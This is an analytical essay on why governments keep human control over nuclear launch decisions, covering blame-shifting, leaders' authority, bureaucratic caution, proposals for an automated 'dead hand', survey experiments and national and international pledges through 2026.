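People want a human to control nuclear weapons partly so that there will be somebody to blame if something goes wrong. But armed forces accept many other weapons that make it hard to find somebody to blame. Navies use the Phalanx gun, and the US Army kept Patriot's automatic mode after the shootdowns of 2003. If the wish for somebody to blame were enough to keep people in control, it should have done so there too. The far greater harm from a mistaken nuclear launch explains part of the difference, but then much of the resistance comes from the amount of harm, not from the wish for somebody to blame.

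Fear of blame can also lead people to delegate. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012) with a four-player game. One player could give everyone five units of money, or give himself and a partner nine each and the other two players one each. He could also let the partner choose. If the partner made the selfish choice, the losers mostly punished the partner rather than the player who had delegated. Players delegated more often when the losers could punish them.

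Machines may offer a similar escape. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a program a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in six were. They apparently found it easier to cheat when they did not have to state the lie themselves. They were not avoiding other people's blame, since nobody was going to punish them. An official who asks targeting software for as many targets as possible by morning is also setting a goal and leaving the details to a machine.

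A president could also use software to deflect blame. If it rated a warning as 99 per cent certain and recommended retaliation, he could say afterwards that he had followed the best advice available. Overruling it and risking being wrong would take unusual courage. But if an official had connected software directly to the missiles and it launched them by mistake, everyone would know whose idea it had been. Fear of blame therefore probably encourages leaders to automate advice but not launch, which is roughly what nuclear states have done.

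Wanting someone to blame would also explain why people insist so firmly on a formal human decision but seem less concerned about how much the person understands. Even if a leader's approval is only a formality, as Lin and Johnson feared, the public has somebody to hold responsible. The president could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. However, a state that simply distrusted machines would also keep a person at the last step and automate much of the rest, so we can't tell from a state's behaviour which motive is stronger.

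An all-out nuclear war would leave little reason to blame anyone. Courts, voters and newspapers might no longer exist, and the officials responsible would probably be dead. Officials already have a strong reason to prevent such a war, because it would kill them and their families, and fear of an inquiry afterwards can add very little. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant for use after the country's leaders had died, when nobody could have disciplined them for switching it on.

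People want to know who is in charge before anything goes wrong, so this wish concerns authority more than blame. Citizens can object to an automatic launcher because they elected a president, not a program, and the objection is just as valid if nobody survives the launch. Bigman and Gray's participants objected even to machine decisions that had turned out well, which a need for someone to blame can't explain.

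Blame matters more after accidents that people survive. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed. Two days later, India announced that a "technical malfunction" during maintenance had caused an accidental launch. In August it dismissed three air force officers because an inquiry had found that they departed from standard procedures. Blaming the equipment had helped India assure a nuclear-armed neighbour that the launch was not deliberate, and dismissing the officers later showed that someone was answerable. A country with an automatic launcher might find it easier to blame a malfunction but harder to be believed, because its enemy would have to accept that nobody had told the machine to fire.

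Stanislav Petrov correctly rejected the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but he still got part of the blame for the machine's mistake. He recalled that a general first praised him and promised a reward, but that investigators then reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm. He thought a reward would have embarrassed the influential people who had built the faulty warning system.

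## Who in governments and armed forces gains or loses from delegation?

Most of the people who would have to approve an automatic launcher would lose from it. A president would give up his most serious decision, some officers would lose their jobs, and the officials who approved the system would be held responsible for its mistakes. Those who would gain most are leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them, who distrust their own generals, or who want to make a threat that nobody would otherwise believe. These interests help explain why governments refuse to delegate the launch, but they are hard to distinguish from sincere worries about safety because an official with either motive would usually say the same thing.

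### Leaders and their generals

American presidents wanted to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves long before a machine could have made it. In 1948 the armed services asked Harry Truman for custody of the country's atomic bombs, which a civilian commission held. Truman refused. James Forrestal, his defence secretary, noted in his diary that the president did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Later presidents gave the services custody of the bombs and let some commanders retaliate if they lost contact with Washington, but otherwise kept the decision for themselves.

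Presidents may therefore object to a machine partly because they don't want anyone else to decide. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council staff, gives a more principled reason in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. He calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision" that draws on a president's experience, feelings and sense of how people at home and abroad will react. If it were only a calculation, Vaddi says, the government could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago.

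Nobody powerful in Washington seems to have wanted to give a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who took part in the same interview, worked at the White House in 2021 and suggested that the United States renounce AI in that decision. He remembers that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would use AI for that.

A leader can keep some control after death without a machine. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, holding back and leaving the decision to the commander. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

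Autocrats have an extra reason to consider handing retaliation to a machine, because the general who would otherwise carry it out could also overthrow them. McGuire believes Russia automated part of its system because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon". This fits the Soviet officers' worry that operators might have pangs of conscience, though McGuire is a former American official describing a rival.

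North Korea may be a second example. A law it passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces and provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may only mean that officers would carry out a plan made in advance, and no public evidence shows that a computer is involved. Either way, Kim can threaten retaliation after his death without letting a general make the decision while he is alive.

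An autocrat who handed control to a machine would still depend on other people. People would have to write the software, maintain the sensors and guard the switch, and any of them could join a plot. Subordinates would also supply the data. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed during the Cold War to compare Soviet and American strength. It was meant to identify when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that matched what their leaders already believed, so the program's results confirmed the leaders' fears. Many of those leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust its numbers.

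An autocrat can also protect himself by dividing control among people who distrust one another. In the early Cold War, the KGB reportedly guarded the Soviet Union's warheads while the armed forces operated the missiles and aircraft. Autocrats commonly distrust their generals, and arrangements like this may be one reason why that distrust has produced only one known system like Perimeter.

### Bombers against missiles

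Armed services have their own reasons to resist machines that replace their people. In the early 1950s, bomber pilots ran the most powerful part of the US Air Force, Strategic Air Command (SAC), under General Curtis LeMay. A long-range ballistic missile would do the bomber's job without a crew. In 1947 the Air Force had cancelled its first project to build one. It began another, Atlas, in 1951, but gave it little money.

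Doubt was reasonable on technical grounds, because atomic warheads were heavy and the Air Force wanted a missile that could cross an ocean and land within 1,500 feet of its target. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reported that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a missile to carry, and so powerful that a miss of two or three miles would not matter. The Air Force then gave Atlas high priority and put General Bernard Schriever in charge of a new organisation to build it.

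LeMay still put bombers first. He wrote in 1955 that he would consider a missile the ultimate weapon once it was accurate, reliable and ready to fire instantly. The early missiles were none of these. But General Thomas White, who became chief of staff in 1957, admitted that flyers were deeply prejudiced in favour of aircraft. He warned them against a "battleship attitude", meaning some admirals' loyalty to the battleship after aircraft carriers had made it obsolete.

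Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that the Air Force's attachment to bombers had delayed the missile by years. The Air Force's defenders blame small budgets and heavy warheads. The speed of the programme after 1954 supports the defenders, because warheads had become lighter while the generals were still loyal to bombers. However, civilian officials, above all Trevor Gardner in the Air Force secretary's office, also had to push the programme through.

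The bomber generals' best argument was that a bomber could turn back after launch and a missile could not. Bombers took hours to reach the Soviet Union, and in the late 1950s SAC used that time in a procedure called positive control, which newspapers called "fail-safe". After a warning, commanders could send the bombers towards their targets, but each crew had to turn round at a set point unless it received a coded order to attack. Commanders could therefore act on an uncertain warning without starting a war.

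SAC's supporters used this argument to defend the B-70, a supersonic bomber that President Eisenhower cut back in 1959. Eisenhower told White that talking about bombers in the missile age was like talking about bows and arrows in the age of gunpowder. President Kennedy reduced the B-70 to a research project in 1961. LeMay, by then chief of staff, appealed to Congress without success, and the manufacturer built only two B-70s.

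The argument for human control was sound, and it also suited the people who made it. Strategic Air Command (SAC) was slow to accept electronic locks on its own weapons because it feared they would delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years SAC set the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, SAC valued human control much more when it helped justify bombers than when it might delay a missile launch.

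The Air Force eventually accepted the missile, partly because of rivalry with the other services. Its pilots might have preferred that no one had ballistic missiles, but they did not want the Army and Navy to have them all. The Army was also developing long-range missiles, until the defence secretary gave the Air Force control of the land-based ones in November 1956, and the Navy was planning to put missiles on submarines. By 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

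Missiles replaced aircrews but left the decision to launch with the president, so this history explains resistance to crewless bombers better than resistance to an automatic launcher. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said that he expected the new B-21 bomber to have a crew and that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. A remotely controlled bomber can turn back, so defenders of crews can no longer argue, as LeMay's generation could, that a crew is what makes it possible to call off an attack. It could also wait in the air much longer. Horowitz and colleagues report that B-2 crews have flown for at most about 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft have flown for 80.

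A safety argument still supports Rand's preference. If the radio link to a crewless bomber fails, or a hacker takes it over, nobody on board can take control of the weapons. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government got hold of it.

Russia has been less cautious about crewless weapons. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that would steer itself across an ocean. At its reported speed of 70 knots, it would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea. Russia and the United States might agree to stop fighting in that time, but radio signals travel badly under water, so Russia might be unable to recall it.

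Automating missile launches would put few people out of work. The Air Force would no longer need crews to turn launch keys, but it would still need people to maintain and guard the missiles. Fear of losing jobs is therefore a weak explanation for the Air Force's refusal to automate launches, especially since missile crews have never had the influence that bomber pilots had in the 1950s.

### The official who signs the approval

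Somebody has to test a new system and certify in writing that it is fit for use. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that "risk-averse government bureaucracies" will be among the first to adopt machine learning for nuclear operations. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how caution can be rational for an official even if it makes everyone else less safe.

Suppose that people make ten serious errors in every 1,000 decisions, and a machine would make five. An official suffers a penalty of 1, perhaps an awkward inquiry, when one of his staff makes an error, and a penalty of 3, perhaps the end of his career, when a machine he approved makes one.

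| | People decide | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 decisions | 10 | 5 |
| Official's penalty per error | 1 | 3 |
| Official's expected penalty | 10 | 15 |

If he approves the machine, he halves the number of errors but raises his own expected penalty by half. More generally, suppose that the machine makes r times as many errors as people, and that each one costs him k times as much. He does better to refuse whenever

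r × k > 1

Here r × k is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. He would gain by approving the machine only if it made fewer than a third as many errors as people.

An official has less reason to refuse a safer machine if he is also penalized for refusing it. Suppose that after every human error, investigators asked why he had turned the machine down, and this raised his penalty from 1 to 1.5. His expected penalty would then be 15 whether he accepted the machine or refused it. Officials rarely face this question, because few people notice the accidents that a rejected machine would have prevented.

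Nobody has measured k, and it could be less than 1. After the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 in 2003, the Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for an officer in the field, although other people had chosen the automatic mode and designed the training. If operators take the blame for a machine's errors, officials have reason to approve machines too readily. The experiments on blame don't settle this, because their questions were mostly about drivers, pilots and commanders rather than the officials who approve machines.

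A fully automatic launcher would have no operator to blame, but its worst mistake might kill the official who approved it. Fear of blame therefore probably matters most for failures that people survive, such as a false alarm that sends bomber crews running to their aircraft. An official who feared blame might reject warning software even if it made fewer mistakes than his staff. Armed forces do keep buying such software, which suggests that the penalty for approving it is modest or that the rewards outweigh it.

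The same officials do not want rules that would stop them automating other things. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon is uncomfortable about drawing any red line beyond the nuclear decision, because more automated weapons could bring a large military advantage. Officials find it much harder to give up weapons they expect to need than a nuclear system they never wanted.

### Which states would be tempted?

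Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most likely to be tempted to delegate are those that doubt their ability to retaliate. Such doubts already affect which errors governments fear. American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials, according to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt that their warning system could detect a sudden strike by stealthy weapons. Partly for this reason, China is investing heavily in AI to support military decisions. Such support falls far short of automatic launch, and China has said that people will keep the decision. But a government that fears missing an attack will tend to set its software to raise the alarm on weaker evidence.

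Missile submarines are the main reason some states can wait when a warning is unclear. Suppose an enemy has an even chance of finding and sinking each submarine, independently of the others. A country with one submarine at sea has a 50 per cent chance of keeping it, while a country with five has a 97 per cent chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.5⁵). However, if a single advance in detection exposed all the submarines at once, the country with five would be no safer than the country with one.

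Specialists disagree about whether AI will bring such an advance. McGuire is "profoundly worried" and thinks the United States can't count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, because software will be able to pick out much fainter signals. Vaddi thinks this is not close to happening, though even a 10 per cent rise in the risk might change how the United States deploys its forces.

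Horowitz and colleagues were more sceptical in 2019. They pointed out that cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited endurance and can send little data through water. An attacker would also need to find, follow and sink every submarine at nearly the same time. These problems come from physics and distance as much as from software, so they should not disappear quickly. But a government that wrongly believed its submarines were exposed would be as tempted as one that was right.

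*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) adds the danger of losing a conventional war. A country whose army was collapsing might turn to nuclear threats and automate its launch to make them more convincing. AI could increase this temptation by speeding up conventional war, since leaders might fear a defeat so fast that they would lose control of their nuclear forces before they could decide what to do. Schwartz and Horowitz, both political scientists, still think most leaders are unlikely to automate launch. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also co-wrote the 2019 paper, so the two works are not independent support for each other.

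### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for automating the American response comes from *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear strategy. They argue that the United States can deter an attack only if its enemies believe it would retaliate. To retaliate, its leaders need time to detect the attack, decide what to do and send an order. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave them less time to do this, a problem Lowther and McGiffin call "attack-time compression".

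An enemy might then believe that it could destroy the president and the command system before anyone gave an order. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that, to prevent this, the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Leaders would choose the responses in advance, and the system would carry them out faster than people could. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that readers would think of *Dr. Strangelove* and *The Terminator*. In their view, a president with time to think would decide better than a machine, but he may not have the time.

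McGuire replies that removing the human decision adds "substantial risk for minimal benefit". He says the United States has already planned for the death of its leaders, and that it trains its officers to carry out a president's order and expects them to do so. If Russia automated because it distrusted its people, an American version of its system would solve a problem the United States does not have. As a former official, McGuire has reason to speak well of the American system, and few outsiders can check whether its back-up arrangements would work.

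The United States also does not need to retaliate quickly, because its submarines would probably survive. Lowther and McGiffin could answthat surviving submarines are useless if nobody is left to give them an order. That is a real problem, but a machine is only one way to solve it. An officer in an airborne command post could give the order hours later. The United States could also copy the British practice and give each submarine commander a letter from the president, saying what to do if the president is killed.

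Despite the name "dead hand," the system would also differ from the Soviet one in what triggers it. Perimeter required both nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. A system designed to overcome attack-time compression would apparently have to act while the enemy's weapons were still on their way, so it would depend on warning data. A false warning like the one in 1979 might set it off.

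Even people who favour more AI in nuclear forces tend to stop short of this proposal. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams think AI could make warning more accurate and help verify arms-control agreements. But they also write, in a passage quoted in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making", because accountable people must make the moral judgement. Schwartz and Horowitz would address the fear behind the proposal more directly, by making retaliatory weapons harder to destroy in a first strike. This would also help in the situation Lowther and McGiffin describe, provided the government also strengthened its communications.

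### Threats that nobody can take back

A leader might also automate nuclear weapons to win a confrontation he had started. A threat to use them against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver sees that he can no longer swerve. In theory, a leader who handed his missiles to a computer would be doing the same thing.

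In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon and keeps the decision for himself. In the other, a computer will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO action. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order.

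The 2025 draft describes three surveys. In the first, of 800 citizens in September 2023, one group was told outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, and another read about a human-controlled threat. On average, the first group thought a launch was 12.3 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed the line. More of them also strongly opposed crossing it, at 20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent of the second group.

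A second survey, of about 1,060 citizens, left out the sentence about the final decision. Automation again made people think a launch more likely. The researchers' 2026 summary reports an increase of over 13 points, probably from this survey, since it refers to more than 1,000 citizens. But the effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. Some of the effect in the first survey may have come from telling people bluntly that no human would decide.

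In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten members. Yet members thought the automated threat hardly more likely to lead to a launch, putting the chance at 39.1 per cent on average, compared with 38.5 per cent for the other version.

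This result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to be careful. Members might also have found it easier to explain a retreat to voters by pointing to something as alarming as an automatic launcher. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results. The study included so few members that the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

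In the first survey, automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed behind the line, by over 13 points. It raised the perceived chance of a launch after NATO crossed the line by about the same amount. By these figures, people would gain no more safety by giving in to an automated threat than to an ordinary one, because automation would add about the same danger whatever NATO did. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of an accident might still help the side making the threat, which makes sense if people expect Russia to switch the system off once NATO gives in.

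In a real crisis, Putin would also have to prove that the system existed. In the survey's scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that it did. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that other countries can't see what a piece of software will do. A leader who automated his launch but couldn't show it would give up control without frightening his adversary.

A leader with an automatic launcher could hardly publish its program, because an enemy would search it for weaknesses. He could announce that he had one. Schwartz and Horowitz think people would more readily believe an autocrat known to distrust his army, or a leader losing a war, and they argue that even a partly believed claim might make an enemy hesitate. But a leader who only pretended to have an automatic launcher could get the same benefit without risking an accidental war. His enemies would know this, and how much leaders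 dislike giving up control, so they would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

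## How have these motives shaped military rules?

Governments have promised to keep a person in charge of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are only a sentence or two long and concern who has the authority to use the weapons. None gives other countries a way to check compliance. The American rules for other weapons are much more detailed about testing, training and responsibility, yet they allow machines to select and attack targets.

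### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (November 2012), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define an appropriate level, so an officer might have to approve every shot, or might only decide to send a weapon into an area where it finds its own targets.

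The Pentagon kept the phrase when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, complained that the revision had not cleared up the ambiguity. American officials have a reason for preferring "judgment" to the more familiar "human in the loop". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that "in the loop" can suggest that somebody controls a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is rarely possible.

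The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before the forces receive them. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request instructions from the operator.

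The exemptions cover weapons that armed forces already rely on. Officials can skip the senior review for supervised systems, such as Patriot and the Phalanx gun, that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or systems "that are not weapon systems". This last exclusion appears to cover software that recommends targets or warns of a missile attack, however closely people follow its output.

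In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* cites the rapid progress of AI and the need for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

### Promises about nuclear weapons

The directive's policy section does not mention nuclear weapons, for which governments have made separate promises. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. That October, the Biden administration made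 almost the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, which called for a human "in the loop" and named the president as the person who decides.

Read literally, the word "informing" in this promise requires a person to take part in the warning and the advice as well as the decision. But none of the three governments has said which actions are critical, and machines already do nearly all missile detection. Shanahan points out that the joint paper does not mention AI. The omission may be an advantage, because the automatic trigger that Soviet engineers designed for their command missiles would break the promise even though it used no AI.

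In 2023 the United States tried to win wider support for the sentence about nuclear weapons. It included the sentence in its draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that any government could endorse. Officials from countries without nuclear weapons objected because, according to Su and colleagues, they feared that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States removed the sentence, and the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The sentence returned in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed that document.

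China accepted a narrower version in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They said nothing about the warnings and advice a leader would base that decision on.

Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This seems to rule out an automatic launcher that a president switches on in advance, since nobody would take action when it fired. But the provision is a statement of policy, not a prohibition, and it would not stop a president from approving whatever a program recommended.

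In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution does not bind the nuclear states.

In May 2026 the Trump administration renewed its predecessor's promise, telling the next Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that it would always keep a human "in the loop", both when officials inform the president's nuclear decisions and when they carry them out. But a month later it removed one of the rules that had put the promise into effect. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the June memorandum replaced both Biden's 2024 memorandum and the guidance associated with it. The guidance had barred agencies from using AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions. The administration gave officials 90 days to write new guidance.

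A law would be harder for a president to withdraw. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still help planners choose the targets in the president's black book. Both houses would have to pass the draft before it became law.

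The texts cover different parts of the process:

| Text | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Human involvement | Assumed to be human | Human involvement |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human in the loop | The president | Human in the loop |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
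| US defence act for 2025 | Not mentioned | The president | Human action |
| Senate committee draft for 2027 | No ban on AI | No AI or autonomy | Depends on how courts read "initiate" |

India told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Pakistan has said it supports the principle and urges every nuclear-weapon state to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from North Korea or from Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

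### Russia's position

Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that Russia had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Russia came closer to one in its report to the 2026 treaty conference, where it said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. This wording still allows Perimeter, which depends on a few duty officers.

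Russia is more guarded about committing to human control of weapons in general. It told the United Nations that human control is an important constraint on weapons with AI, and that the person who decides to use force is responsible for the decision. But it opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. This objection has some merit because governments that use these phrases mean different things by them. It also suits a country that wants few limits on its weapons, and some analysts think Russia is resisting such limits to gain a military advantage.

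Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missiles, gave a more practical reason in December 2024. He told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his force had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing even for some routine tasks. He also said that such powerful weapons need constant human attention. His first reason could disappear if the technology improved, but the American, British and French promise contains no such condition.

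### The Shenzhen meetings of November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of his television interview on 20 November. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "SI", the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

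If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers more kinds of weapon than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, but requires less. A nuclear strike would certainly count as a major military action, but "involved" is weaker than "control". A general who ordered a campaign and let software choose every target could claim he had been involved. Bessent was describing a private conversation, and the report includes neither an agreed text nor a Chinese account of it.

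In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's government said it was essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems remain under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The Reuters article mentions no provision on AI.

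### The motives behind the wording

Leaders' wish to keep the decision for themselves is the easiest motive to see in the nuclear promises. The American promise refers to the president, and Russia's refers to its highest leaders. Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Each promise would exclude a general acting on his own about as firmly as it excludes a machine, as one would expect from governments that worried about their own officers long before AI.

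The rules for all kinds of weapon reflect the wish to have somebody to blame. Under the Department of Defense's ethical principles, its personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. The Senate committee wants commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Naming them could make them the moral crumple zone that Elish described. But the directive also puts senior officials' names on the approval of a new weapon, and the committee would require forces to record how a system selected its targets. Investigators could use those records to trace a mistake to somebody other than the last person to touch the controls.

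Some of the directive's rules reflect concern about how people supervise machines. Designers must make the controls easy for a trained operator to understand, and must show clearly which actions the machine will perform and which it leaves to the operator. Kahn notes that the Political Declaration of 2023 refers to automation bias. The nuclear promises contain nothing similar, although a tired officer can misread a missile warning as easily as a Patriot crew can misread a radar track.

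The nuclear promises do not mention testing either, while the directive for other weapons has a section on it. If governments refused to automate the launch mainly because nobody can test the machine, they would probably say so, as Karakaev did, or leave themselves free to reconsider. Most have not left themselves that option. Drafters of a one-sentence promise may simply have left out their reasons, but the omission suggests that governments cared at least as much about authority and responsibility as about error rates.

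A testing requirement also depends on having people to do the tests. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that autonomous systems work against "adaptive adversaries". But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Maven and the new targeting doctrine

Armed forces have been much quicker to use software in decisions about conventional targets. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, with Shanahan as its first director. By 2026 planners were using its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran. People still approved the strikes, so officials could say there was a human in the loop, but their approval did not prevent a strike on a school in Minab.

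The Pentagon has since prepared to give machines a larger role. In April 2026 it approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its doctrine on how the American armed forces choose their targets. Bloomberg journalists read the document, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person "on the loop" instead. It adds that faster wars and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

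When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human was always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine concerns the future. The official also promised human involvement only in decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

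In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He said that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supported it. The Senate committee had recommended such a command in the same draft act that would ban AI from the nuclear decision, and had urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI elsewhere.

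American rules are therefore strictest where the armed forces want automation least. Commanders choosing hundreds of targets a day gain a great deal from faster software, and a mistaken strike, however terrible, does not usually threaten their own country's survival. A president may never have to make a nuclear decision, and would gain only a few minutes by leaving it to a machine. The Pentagon gives up almost nothing by banning automatic launch, so the ban is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would behave if automation offered a large advantage in nuclear war.

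The two kinds of system are also hard to separate. Shanahan warns that image-recognition models like those in Maven, or a language model that an analyst uses for an unrelated task, could shape the information that reaches a nuclear decision-maker. He notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many other networks and sensors feed into those systems or could do so.

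### Does a human in the loop deliver what the rules promise?

In a 2024 paper for Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita used the Patriot shootdowns to argue that a human operator can't be relied on to prevent a machine's mistakes. Kahn argued more broadly in her 2025 paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania that the idea of a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security". Armed forces have never had a general rule that a person must control every tool directly, she writes, and such a rule can overload the people the tool was meant to help.

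Kahn would rather rely on testing, training and well-designed procedures. She thinks armed forces could become better at this than private companies, because they can control who uses a system and how. The West Point experiment gives her some support, since cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did. The Army's record with Patriot is less encouraging, because the Army had the same control over its crews and trained them to trust the machine. Kahn was also writing about military AI in general, where a commander can try a system, find its faults and change the training, which isn't possible with a nuclear launch.

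Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, apply a similar criticism to nuclear weapons. They object that a promise of human control describes how a system is arranged, not how safe it is. They want governments to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, and suggest less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year as an example. Each state could then arrange its people and machines as it liked, provided it stayed below the limit.

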